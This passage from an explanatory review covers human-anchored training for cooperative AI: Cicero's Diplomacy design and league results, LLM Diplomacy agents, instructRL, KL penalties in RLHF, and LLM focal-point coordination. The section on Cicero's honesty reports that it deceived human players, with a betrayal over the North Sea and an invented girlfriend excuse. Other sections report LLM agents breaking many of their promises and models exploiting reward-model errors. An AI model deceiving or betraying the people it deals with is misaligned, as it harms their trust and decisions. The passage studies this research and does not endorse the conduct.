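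If a player promised support and then attacked, this procedure would normally label the promise with the intent to support, not to attack. The dialogue model therefore learns to write messages that match the plan it receives, even when it trains on messages from players who lied.

During play, the intent contains the action Cicero currently plans for itself and an action for the message's recipient. The recipient's action is the one that would help Cicero most, among those the recipient is reasonably likely to take and people would be likely to discuss. To measure the effect of intents, two Diplomacy experts from the research team rated messages for 126 situations without knowing which model had written each message.

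| Information given to the dialogue model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Most of the improvement in fitting the board came from showing the model the board. Intents mainly helped the messages agree with Cicero's plan.

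Several filters then check each message. Sixteen classifiers, trained to distinguish human messages from corrupted or machine-written ones, together rejected 53% of candidates in the league games. Another filter checks for messages that contradict the intent. It caught 65% of them in a test with only 20 such messages. A third filter estimates how each message would affect the recipient's moves. When the choice of message matters enough, Cicero generates eight candidates and discards the three that would hurt it most. This helps keep Cicero from revealing an attack to its target.

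The filters miss some errors. In one game, Cicero asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move.

### Self-play without conversation

Cicero judges plans with a value function, a network that estimates each player's final score from the board position. There were too few human games to train a good one, so the designers used self-play with a human anchor, as they had for Diplodocus. But players in the full game coordinate through private messages, and simulating millions of conversations would have taken far too much compute.

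Bakhtin and colleagues avoided this by cloning the moves of all seven players jointly. Suppose Germany and France agree in private that Germany will support a French move, half the time into the Ruhr and half the time into Munich. Separate clones of the two players would each choose the Ruhr half the time, so they would match only half the time. A joint clone would choose the Ruhr for both players half the time and Munich for both the other half, which reproduces the result of their conversation even though the clone outputs only moves.

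The designers used this joint policy τ as the anchor. With Qᵢ(*a*ᵢ) as player *i*'s expected score from action *a*ᵢ, the improved joint policy is

π(*a*₁, …, *a*₇) ∝ τ(*a*₁, …, *a*₇) · exp([Q₁(*a*₁) + … + Q₇(*a*₇)]/λ).

If the two territories are equally valuable, the policy stays at half and half, with zero probability of a mismatch. If Munich is worth 0.02 more to France and makes no difference to Germany, then at λ = 0.03, the value used in training, the probability that both players choose Munich rises from 50% to 66%. Calculating this policy exactly for seven players would involve more than ten billion combinations of moves, so the training program approximated it by sampling and moved the network a small step toward the result each time.

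In games with six clones that coordinated their moves, an agent using the resulting value function scored 55%, compared with 47% for one using Diplodocus's training method. When the other agents moved independently, it scored 22%, compared with 26% for the Diplodocus method. The joint anchor therefore helps when the other players coordinate, as people who talk to each other can. Self-play also helped in tests with conversation. In games with six agents that imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0%, compared with 25.8% when its value function was trained on human games alone.

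### Results in a human league

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It faced 82 people and averaged 25.8% of the points, while they averaged 12.4%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five.

The website told users that it took part in AI research, but the players did not know that an AI was in their game. Bakhtin and colleagues withheld this partly because people in an earlier no-press experiment had tried to identify the agent to attack it. No message during the games indicated that anyone had recognized Cicero, though one player voiced a suspicion after a game. Short negotiations probably helped Cicero go unnoticed, since people also make odd mistakes when they are in a hurry.

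### How much of the success came from talking?

Cicero's high scores might come from better tactics rather than good cooperation. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested this in 24 new games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. They told the players that a computer was taking part.

Cicero won 20 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. A better sign of its strength is that it averaged more supply centers than people did with each of the seven countries, though only slightly more with Italy.

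To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded what each player planned before the conversation. They counted an attempt as successful if the player then made a suggested move that had not been in the original plan. Cicero's attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9% of the time, while people's attempts to persuade each other succeeded 21.1%. Cicero and people attempted persuasion about equally often per message.

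This could mean that Cicero argues badly, but people may also have trusted it less because they suspected it was a machine. They thought 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also lied to it more often. By their own labels, about 5% of their messages to Cicero were lies (273 messages), compared with 2% of their messages to each other (45). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold grudges. An agent that uses words as people do may still not benefit from human norms of trust if people don't think those norms apply to machines.

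It is less clear how well the players could recognize Cicero. Their average score, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed bots and false alarms, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. But roughly two thirds of a typical player's opponents were copies of Cicero, so if the score is for detecting bots rather than humans, a player could get almost 0.8 by calling every opponent a bot.

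Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three players could send messages and four could not. The best type of message added only 0.2 supply centers over random messages from old games, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers. Meta found a larger effect in its tests, where a version that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5% in games with six full copies of Cicero. An equal share would be 14.3%. The two experiments used different comparisons, and neither included people.

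Meta's experiments with imitation agents show why such tests can mislead. Cicero's result fell from 32.0% to 13.7% when it sent no messages, but rose to 50.4% when it sent about four times as many. Removing the intents and filters did not lower its result. The imitation agents had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages are usually allies, so they responded to how much Cicero wrote rather than what it said.

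In the league games, Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player made it. This happened 2.6 times per game with Cicero's final orders, but only 2.1 times with the orders it would have given before the conversation. The human players averaged 3.5. Cicero therefore used conversation to coordinate with people, though less than they did, so its lead in points must owe a great deal to tactics.

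### Was Cicero honest?

Cicero's designers describe it in their paper as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the game transcripts and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and once England believed this, it told Germany they could attack. In another, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it first. After a ten-minute server failure, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. According to Philstar's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024), Meta did not contest the findings but described Cicero as "purely a research project".

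Part of the disagreement is about what honesty requires. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* calls Cicero honest in the sense that its messages are always meant to convey its actual plan, though it can leave things out or change the plan mid-conversation. Park and colleagues count systematically producing false beliefs as deception if it serves some goal other than the truth. By that definition, an agent can deceive people even if each message matches its plan at the time.

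Cicero's design permits this in several ways. It recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and an earlier promise affects the new plan only through the weak anchor. The planner chooses actions only for the current turn. The intent for later turns comes from a model of what people would do, so a promise about next year need not reflect any plan of Cicero's. The promise to defend England, which depended on a future invasion, may have been such a promise. The third filter also discards truthful messages if they would hurt Cicero too much. Noam Brown, one of Cicero's designers, acknowledged in Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* that the bot would sometimes "strategically leave out information".

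Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero misled people, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues estimated a rate by using software to compare promised moves with actual orders. By this measure, Cicero broke commitments less often than people did. It broke one in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other. However, only about half of the cases the software flagged were real broken commitments, and it could not detect a false offer of alliance that named no specific move.

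### Does a human anchor also carry human deception?

People lie in Diplomacy, and an agent that imitates them may learn to lie as well. The clearest example is the girlfriend story, in which Cicero had no information about why it had been absent and produced the kind of excuse a person might give. The designers knew that the dialogue model tended to invent details about its personal life, so they blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", to reduce this.

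Cicero's behavior-cloned model for predicting orders learned from games in which people broke promises, so it gives betrayal some probability even after a friendly conversation. The planner then raises that probability if betrayal increases the expected reward. With λ at 0.003, even a small expected gain can raise it substantially, so much of the tendency to betray comes from the reward.

Removing the human data would not prevent deception. Park and colleagues also describe how the poker program Pluribus, which learned from scratch by self-play, bluffed human players into folding. Any agent that gains from other players' mistaken beliefs has an incentive to encourage them. Human data adds the ability to do so in convincing English.

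The anchor cannot distinguish useful conventions from harmful ones, because it penalizes all departures from human play in the same way. Cicero's designers therefore had to address lying by other means, such as the intents. A stronger anchor would lower Cicero's score and make it keep its promises only about as often as people do.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses the value function from Cicero's planning system to identify proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

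A weak anchor also lets an agent break conventions unrelated to lying. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls that Diplodocus once moved into an Austrian home center early in a game. Human players would often take this as an act of war.

### Diplomacy agents built on general language models

Cicero needed a large record of Diplomacy games and a purpose-built planner, but newer language models can play without either. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that describes the board in words, lists the legal moves and lets models negotiate. Each model they ranked played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. On a scale that combines survival, supply centers and early victory, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2 ± 3.1, and the lowest score was 29.4.

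The models were fluent in English but played Diplomacy poorly. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of their orders. Under the original instructions, Mistral-Small left its units in place 58.9% of the time, which wastes turns. Aggressive instructions reduced this to 24.1%, and similar instructions raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three in ten games to nine in ten. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may make fewer such errors.

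Duffy and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether four of the models kept their promises. On average, the models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi-K2) of their promises. Cicero's 0.76% is not comparable because it is a share of all messages, not of promises. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would restrict them most. Incompetence could explain part of the difference, because support orders were often invalid and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

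Negotiation does not always help these models. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but with messages its lead was only 0.65, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that good relationships made o3 reluctant to attack its allies. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) likewise found that negotiation often hurt strong planners such as o1. The models' messages almost always matched their stated objectives, but most models lacked the flexibility of skilled human negotiators.

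Training for the game still makes a difference. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with COS-PLAY, an agent that builds a collection of reusable skills. Both played Austria, which starts with three supply centers, and both reached seven in their best games. But GPT-5.4 typically finished with four and came close to elimination in 27% of games, while COS-PLAY never fell below three.

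It remains unclear whether a general model would now do better than Cicero in games with people. Duffy and colleagues' games had no human players, and neither did those in *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), where seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played a version of Diplomacy set in ancient China.

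## How can a language model stand in for the human policy?

Cicero's designers could clone human players because a website had recorded more than 125,000 games. Most tasks have no such record. A pretrained language model can assign a probability to any action that can be described in words, so it could replace the clone as the anchor policy. But its probabilities come from what people have written, which is not the same as what they do.

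### From a written instruction to a policy

*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) introduced instructRL. A person describes the desired way of playing in a sentence or two, and a language model turns the description into an anchor policy.

The first test was Say-Select, a game with five balls, some worth 1 point and the rest −1. Only Alice sees the values. On each turn she says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or quits, which ends the game. Any ball he picks up goes back on the table and is worth −1 from then on. The natural plan is for Bob to take the ball Alice names and to quit when she repeats a number, since that ball is now worth −1. Many other conventions earn the same score, and ordinary reinforcement learning produced arbitrary ones.

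instructRL builds Bob's anchor policy as follows:

1. The prompt opens with the instruction, "I should select the same number as my partner."
2. A program adds Alice's latest number and the beginning of a sentence about what Bob should select.
3. GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, scores each possible ending: the numbers 1 to 5, or 0 for quitting.
4. The program converts the scores into probabilities τ(*a*) that add up to 1.

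Bob learns the value Q(*a*) of each action from the reward, but he chooses the action with the highest

Q(*a*) + λ ln τ(*a*), with λ = 0.25.

Cicero uses the same rule for its final choice of moves. If two codes are equally good, Bob takes the one to which the language model gives the higher probability. A large enough difference in reward can still outweigh the model's probabilities. Picking up a bad ball leaves Bob a point worse off than quitting, so he does it only if the model gives it more than e^(1/0.25), or about 55, times the probability of quitting. This mattered because GPT-J could not tell when to quit, as it was given only Alice's latest number, whereas Bob saw her last two. In all ten training runs, Bob and Alice arrived at the natural plan.

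### Two conventions in Hanabi

Experienced Hanabi players often use color hints to mean "play this card" and rank hints to mean "save this card". The reverse works equally well. Hu and Sadigh wrote an instruction for each convention. Under the color version, the agent was to play cards whose color its partner had just pointed out, and otherwise to consider hinting a color.

GPT-3.5 was asked, for every combination of a partner's last move and a possible response, whether the agent should respond that way. The prompts did not include the rules, the cards or the rest of the game. A "yes" counted as 1 and a "no" as 0. In the main version of the method, this scoring made an approved action e (about 2.7) times as likely as a rejected one under the anchor policy.

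The resulting anchor was weak. λ started at 0.15, so approval was worth 0.15 points, and the researchers halved λ every 50,000 training batches until it was below 0.01. A small early preference can be enough to establish a convention, because the convention can outlast the penalty that selected it, as in the Left/Right game.

The agents mostly gave the kind of hint their instruction named, whereas agents trained without an instruction used both kinds. All of them played about equally well, scoring 23.78 (color), 23.92 (rank) and 23.96 (no instruction) in self-play. Agents from separate runs of each method also played well together, but this can't be credited to the language model, because agents trained without an instruction still scored 23.77 when paired across runs. All the agents started from a level-1 off-belief policy, which has no conventions and uses both kinds of hint.

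Ten people then each played one game with the agent trained without an instruction, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

| Agent | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, player not told | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, player told | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 |

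The last two rows differ by 10.9 points, about 2.8 standard errors if the games are independent. People did better because they had read the convention. Training on an instruction did not make the agents easier to play with for people who hadn't seen it. An accurate description of the first agent might have helped just as much, but Hu and Sadigh did not test this, and a strategy that mixes both kinds of hint is harder to describe.

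For both instructions, the language model's answers to all 3,852 questions matched those of a simple rule-based program, so the program could have replaced the model. The model's advantage is that people can state a convention in ordinary words instead of programming it. The convention came from the instruction, so the experiment does not show that GPT-3.5 had learned how people play Hanabi.

The method tolerates some wrong answers from the language model. A shorter instruction led GPT-3.5 to answer about 3% of the questions wrongly, but when agents trained with it were paired with the original agents, they scored within 0.06 points of the originals. Randomly flipping 10% to 15% of the answers did no noticeable harm. However, the anchor has to be applied during training. When Hu and Sadigh added it to an agent that was already trained, the agent's score with a color-hinting partner rose only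 from 21.86 to 22.04.

### Efficient signals that stay close to ordinary meanings

People often stretch the meaning of words to suit the context. Someone might call a bluish purple patch "blue" if the only other patch is a purer purple, and a listener who has never met the speaker will usually pick the right one. Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023), in *Regularized Conventions*, model this as a signalling game. As in Lewis's game, both players earn a point if the listener guesses the speaker's meaning from the utterance. The speaker may lose points for a longer utterance, and each player loses λ times the KL divergence from a default semantics, which describes how people produce and interpret words when they know nothing about the context. The piKL-hedge algorithm then searches for an equilibrium.

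One of their examples concerns the word "some". If Avery ate all the cookies, it is literally true that Avery ate some of them, yet people who hear "some" usually conclude "not all". Suppose that none, some but not all, and all are equally likely, and that speakers by default use words like this:

| Meaning | Says "none" | Says "some" | Says "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Some but not all | 0 | 1 | 0 |
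| All | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A listener who hears "some" gives each of its two possible meanings a default probability of one half. "None" and "all" are unambiguous.

Let *s* be the probability that a speaker who means "all" says "all", and *l* the probability that the listener takes "some" to mean "not all". Saying "all" always works, while saying "some" works with probability 1 − *l*, so "all" has an advantage of *l*. For the listener, the algorithm values each interpretation by how often a speaker with that meaning would use the word. That is 1 for "not all" and 1 − *s* for "all", a difference of *s*. Since the defaults are even, an equilibrium must satisfy

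ln [*s*/(1 − *s*)] = *l*/λ and ln [*l*/(1 − *l*)] = *s*/λ.

(This λ is three times the penalty weight in the utilities, because each meaning comes up a third of the time.)

With λ = 0.2 and a listener who starts at the default, *l* = 0.5, the speaker's best policy is to say "all" 92% of the time. A listener who expects this takes "some" to mean "not all" 99% of the time, which makes "all" even more attractive to the speaker. Both probabilities settle at 99.3%. They settle at 84% when λ = 0.5 and at 66% when λ = 1.

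The players arrive at the human reading of "some" using only the literal meanings and the benefit of being understood, even though the default semantics doesn't contain that reading. Weakening the penalty makes the reading more definite. Unlike in the Left/Right game, there is no point at which a weaker penalty might let the players adopt the opposite code, because the default gives zero probability to saying "all" when the meaning is "not all".

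Jacob and colleagues compared the model with judgments that the psychologist Michael Frank had collected from people in four small reference games. With the best settings for each method, the model's predictions correlated with the judgments at 95.96%, compared with 95.07% for the Rational Speech Acts theory. A purely literal listener reached 73.57%. The model and Rational Speech Acts tied on three of the four games, so the model's slight advantage came from a single game.

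They also tested how well the model could interpret real descriptions, using almost 47,000 utterances in which people described one of three colors to a partner. The model picked the intended color 83.62% of the time, compared with 83.41% for Rational Speech Acts and 83.34% for a literal listener, so reasoning about the speaker added almost nothing here. A listener that computed a plain best response did much worse, at 74.28%.

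The default semantics in these experiments came from small tables or from networks trained on the color descriptions. A pretrained language model could supply defaults for far more words, but its probabilities also depend on how the model is prompted.

### Making one model's answers agree

A language model can answer a question by generating an answer or by judging whether a proposed answer is correct, and the two methods often disagree. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) treats them as two players, a generator and a discriminator, who need a shared code. The generator receives a random label, "correct" or "incorrect", and picks an answer from a list. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses the label, and both score 1 if the guess is right.

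The players could score perfectly with an absurd code. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the generator might say "Nairobi" to signal "correct" and "Honolulu" to signal "incorrect", and the discriminator might interpret the answers that way. Neither would gain by changing alone. To rule out such codes, the researchers used the model's own probabilities as the two anchor policies and ran piKL with λ = 0.1. This changes the ranking of the candidate answers but not the language model itself.

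They tested Meta's 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on several sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Rescaled" means they ranked answers by the generator's initial anchor policy, which compares an answer's probability when the model is asked for a correct answer with its probability when the model is asked for an incorrect one.

| Questions and model | Generating | Generating, rescaled | Judging | Consensus |
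|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (ARC-Challenge), 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| Reading (RACE-High), 7B | 46.4 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
| Many subjects (MMLU), 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| Many subjects (MMLU), 13B | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH), 13B | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

The game improves on ordinary generation in every row, but much of the gain on science and reading comes from the rescaling, which can be done without the game. On HHH, the 13B model did better by just judging each answer. Adjusting λ for that task raised the consensus score to 70.6.

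The anchor works here because the model already associates "Honolulu" with being correct. The penalty favors whatever the model found probable at the start, so it would also favor a widespread falsehood. Both players also come from the same model, so a high score does not show that other models or people would understand its signals.

### The KL penalty in training on human feedback

Developers of chatbots have long used a similar penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose between pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. A training program then adjusts the language model's policy π to maximize

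[expected reward of π] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is a fixed reference model and β does the job of λ. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control, which researchers adapted for language models in 2019. The best policy gives each response *x* the probability

π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / Z,

where *r*(*x*) is its reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Apart from the names of the symbols, this is the piKL formula for an agent whose partners' behavior is fixed.

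Suppose the reference model answers thanks with "you're welcome" three times as often as "no problem". If the reward model scores the two equally, the ratio stays at three to one. If it scores "no problem" 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, the odds shift by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and "no problem" makes up 71% of these replies.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(*r*(*x*)/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. In the short proof given in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), one rewrites the reward in terms of π\*, and the whole objective becomes

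β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as bringing the model as close as possible to the posterior.

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. Researchers have seen models lose fluency and variety this way in translation, summarization and dialogue. An objective without the penalty also doesn't determine how often the model should use each of two equally rewarded responses.

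The Bayesian reading describes the ideal result of training, which real networks only approximate. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain some regularities in experiments and gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. The penalty may also matter less in practice than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that using an explicit penalty often changes the result little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference.

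### Where the comparison with piKL breaks down

In Diplomacy, the value of a move depends on what the other players do, whereas a reward model gives a language model's response the same score whatever anyone does next. One advantage, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, is that the penalized objective then has a single best policy, so there are no tipping points between rival equilibria. The disadvantage is that a response can earn reward without anyone having to understand it and act on it. Ignoring a convention can make a driver crash, but it lowers a language model's reward only if the reward model has learned to detect it.

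Raters are an imperfect substitute for partners. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, raters agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices adds errors of its own. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main reason for the penalty is that the language model may otherwise learn to exploit these errors, so keeping human conventions is at most a side effect.

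Some newer training does include a partner. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, an agent learning to use tools can ask clarifying questions, and a language model answers them as a simulated user. The agent therefore learns which questions work with that model, not necessarily with people.

The choice of reference also matters. piKL's anchor remains the original human clone. In language-model training, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reference is usually a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Suppose the pretrained model follows some convention 90% of the time, and supervised fine-tuning reduces this to 50%. The later penalty is measured from the fine-tuned model, so it does not apply to that change and would even penalize reversing it.

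The choice of reference model varies. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) says the reference is often the base model, before any fine-tuning. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) mentions variants that use the current policy as the reference, which leaves the model free to drift over time.

Finally, a clone's training data records people doing the task, while text on the web contains what people thought worth writing, such as advice, arguments and stories. It probably leaves out many habits that everyone takes for granted. How often people repeat a claim is also a poor guide to its truth. The Consensus Game cites evidence that larger models had become more likely to repeat common falsehoods. But people write about far more activities than anyone has logged move by move, so a language model may have learned conventions for activities where no clone could be trained.

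### Which recipes still use the penalty?

Much recent training uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. The penalized objective has the same form, but there may be no learned reward model to exploit, which removes one reason for the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls dropping the penalty "a common practice" and reports that this let the model change more without destabilizing training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the penalty but varied its strength, and found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in areas such as mathematics.

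*K2-Horizon* trained separate experts in knowledge work, tool use, search, reasoning and following instructions, and then merged them. It used no KL penalty for any of them, although many of the rewards came from language models acting as judges, which can make exploitable errors much as reward models do.

Other results favor keeping the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* warns that without it the objective no longer refers to the base model, so the model may forget what it knew. In *Target Policy Optimization*, removing the penalty caused a standard algorithm's errors to increase during training when rewards were rare. Those models learned from scratch, and the reference was a recent snapshot of the model itself, so the result concerns stability rather than human behavior. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that some estimators of the divergence produce biased updates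 and can make training collapse, while unbiased ones led to models that performed better, including on tasks outside the training domain. Faulty estimates may therefore explain some of the penalty's poor reputation.

Even without the penalty, training starts from an earlier version of the model, and developers usually limit the size of each update. In Hanabi, starting from a human policy without a penalty was not enough to preserve human conventions. But those agents were adapting to copies of themselves, and a language model answering math problems does not do that.

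Some developers now use KL divergence to combine models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten specialist models by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then training a single model to minimize a weighted sum of its divergences from them. The specialists serve as anchors, but reinforcement learning has already changed them, so they may have lost some of the pretrained model's conventions.

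*GLM-5* (2026) reports that training in stages can degrade skills learned earlier, so its developers use the final stage to pull the model back toward checkpoints from earlier stages. They also include responses by expert human writers as "stylistic and qualitative anchors", because optimizing on model-written text alone tends to make the prose verbose and formulaic. These responses bring human behavior into training through the data, without an explicit penalty for departing from it.

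## Do language models already share conventions?

People have written down a great many conventions, from the meaning of "green" to the hint systems of keen Hanabi players. If language models learn these conventions in pretraining, they might coordinate without the special training that game-playing agents needed. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human text records the conventions that people use.
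2. Pretraining on that text teaches a model those conventions.
3. Models from different developers learn largely the same conventions, because they learn from similar text.
4. Fine-tuning leaves the conventions in place.
5. Therefore, language models can coordinate with one another, and with people, without having trained together.

The first three premises can fail separately. A convention may be so well known that nobody writes it down. A model may be able to describe a convention but not act on it. Where text suggests several conventions, different models may follow different ones.

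### Salient options

Focal points are a good test of shared conventions because people agree on them without any signal. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions from a 2010 experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions, such as a choice between Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The instructions had three versions: pick any option, guess what a partner will pick, or try to pick the same option as a partner who is trying to do the same.

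The agreement index is the probability that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, the index is about 1 if everyone chooses at random and 5 if everyone chooses the same option. The table shows averages for people, three Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba. The last column shows how the human index changed when the researchers mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

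| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen | Change when GPT-oss joins people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | +0.09 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | −0.17 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | −0.54 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | −0.19 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | −0.68 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | −0.87 |

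Models from one family agree with each other about as well as people do, or better. But much of this agreement comes from the models being similar to each other. People who can pick anything follow their own tastes, and they agree far more when asked to coordinate. The models' scores rise only slightly when the instruction changes from "pick" to "coordinate". When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three developers, people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions that involved a partner.

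The last column bears most directly on coordination with people. If half the answers in the mixed group came from GPT-oss, then a quarter of random pairs consist of two people, a quarter of two model answers, and half of one of each. On the Nottingham "coordinate" questions, the mixed group's index is 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. The model's index with itself cannot be much below 1, so the index for a person paired with the model can be at most about

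2 · (1.31 − 2.18/4 − 1/4) = 1.03.

GPT-oss matched people no more often than a random choice would have, partly because the instructions told the model that its partner was another language model. When the prompt instead said that the partner was a person from Nottingham and asked the model to choose accordingly, adding GPT-oss still lowered the index, but by less (0.49).

Models can also score a high index while choosing differently from people. When asked to pick the same option as a partner from Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to pick whichever option was listed first. A prompt recommending the option most unlike the others raised the models' index to 2.86, almost the same as the human 2.88, but they were now choosing Ontario, the only option in Canada. On a question about prizes, the same prompt led the models to favor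 "win nothing", whereas people chose "win money".

Sometimes the models had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. With the prompt about Nottingham, they chose Saturday night almost every time, as people do when they have to match a partner. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option, even though the experimenters had shuffled the order. With the Nottingham prompt and high reasoning effort, it often chose 1978 from a list of years because the local football club won the league that year. People trying to guess a partner's choice favored 2000.

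GPT-oss-120B did better with people in the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players separately assign each disk on a board to one player or the other and lose points on any disk they assign differently. In recorded games between people, the two players' combined score averaged 51.5. When GPT-oss-120B was paired with recorded human choices, the total was about 61, though the 20-billion-parameter version did much worse. A simple program that gave each disk to the nearer player reached at least 66. Nearness is an obvious way to divide things on a board, and the larger model seems to use it much as people do.

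### Arbitrary signals

The models in the main focal-point comparison date from 2025 or earlier. Hayler and colleagues tested newer models on nine small games, each built around one coordination problem. "Text agents" chose each move as it came up, while "code agents" wrote a program that played both roles. In the prompts, the researchers told each agent that it would play with independently developed partners and asked it to maximize its score with them.

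In the cat-and-dog game, two players who share a light code score 10, players with opposite codes score −10, and removing the barrier gives a safe 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for a cat, though its reasoning acknowledged that either code was arbitrary. As Bob, the player who guesses the animal, GPT-5.2 called the opposite code the "natural convention" and guessed "dog". Some models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, turned the light on for either animal, so their signal carried no information.

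As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the barrier only about 5% of the time and otherwise just turned the light on, as if the two shared a code. If pretraining had given the light a settled meaning, the model could have used it to score 10, but it had no such code. A partner who sees a light that is always on can do no better than bail out for 0.5, so this policy could average at most about 0.7, compared with 5 for always removing the barrier.

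Code agents show the difference between agreeing with oneself and agreeing with others most clearly:

| Code agents in the cat-and-dog game | Own program in both roles | Other runs of the same model | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average of five models | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

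The figures in the middle column are rough because they come from only three pairs of programs per model. Still, Gemini and GPT-5.2 each wrote programs that worked with programs from their own other runs but failed with those from other developers' models. Self-play produces the same pattern across random seeds, except that here the arbitrary conventions vary by model rather than by training run.

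The programs' codes were systematic. Many agents tried to order the words alphabetically but put "on" before "off", which pairs "cat" with "on" and "dog" with "off". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". Human text supports both orderings, so learning from it does not determine which one an agent will use. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Translating the game into German or giving the light two colors changed how often some text agents removed the barrier, though neither change affected the payoffs.

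More capable models have not reliably solved the problem. The table shows how often three newer text agents removed the barrier at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
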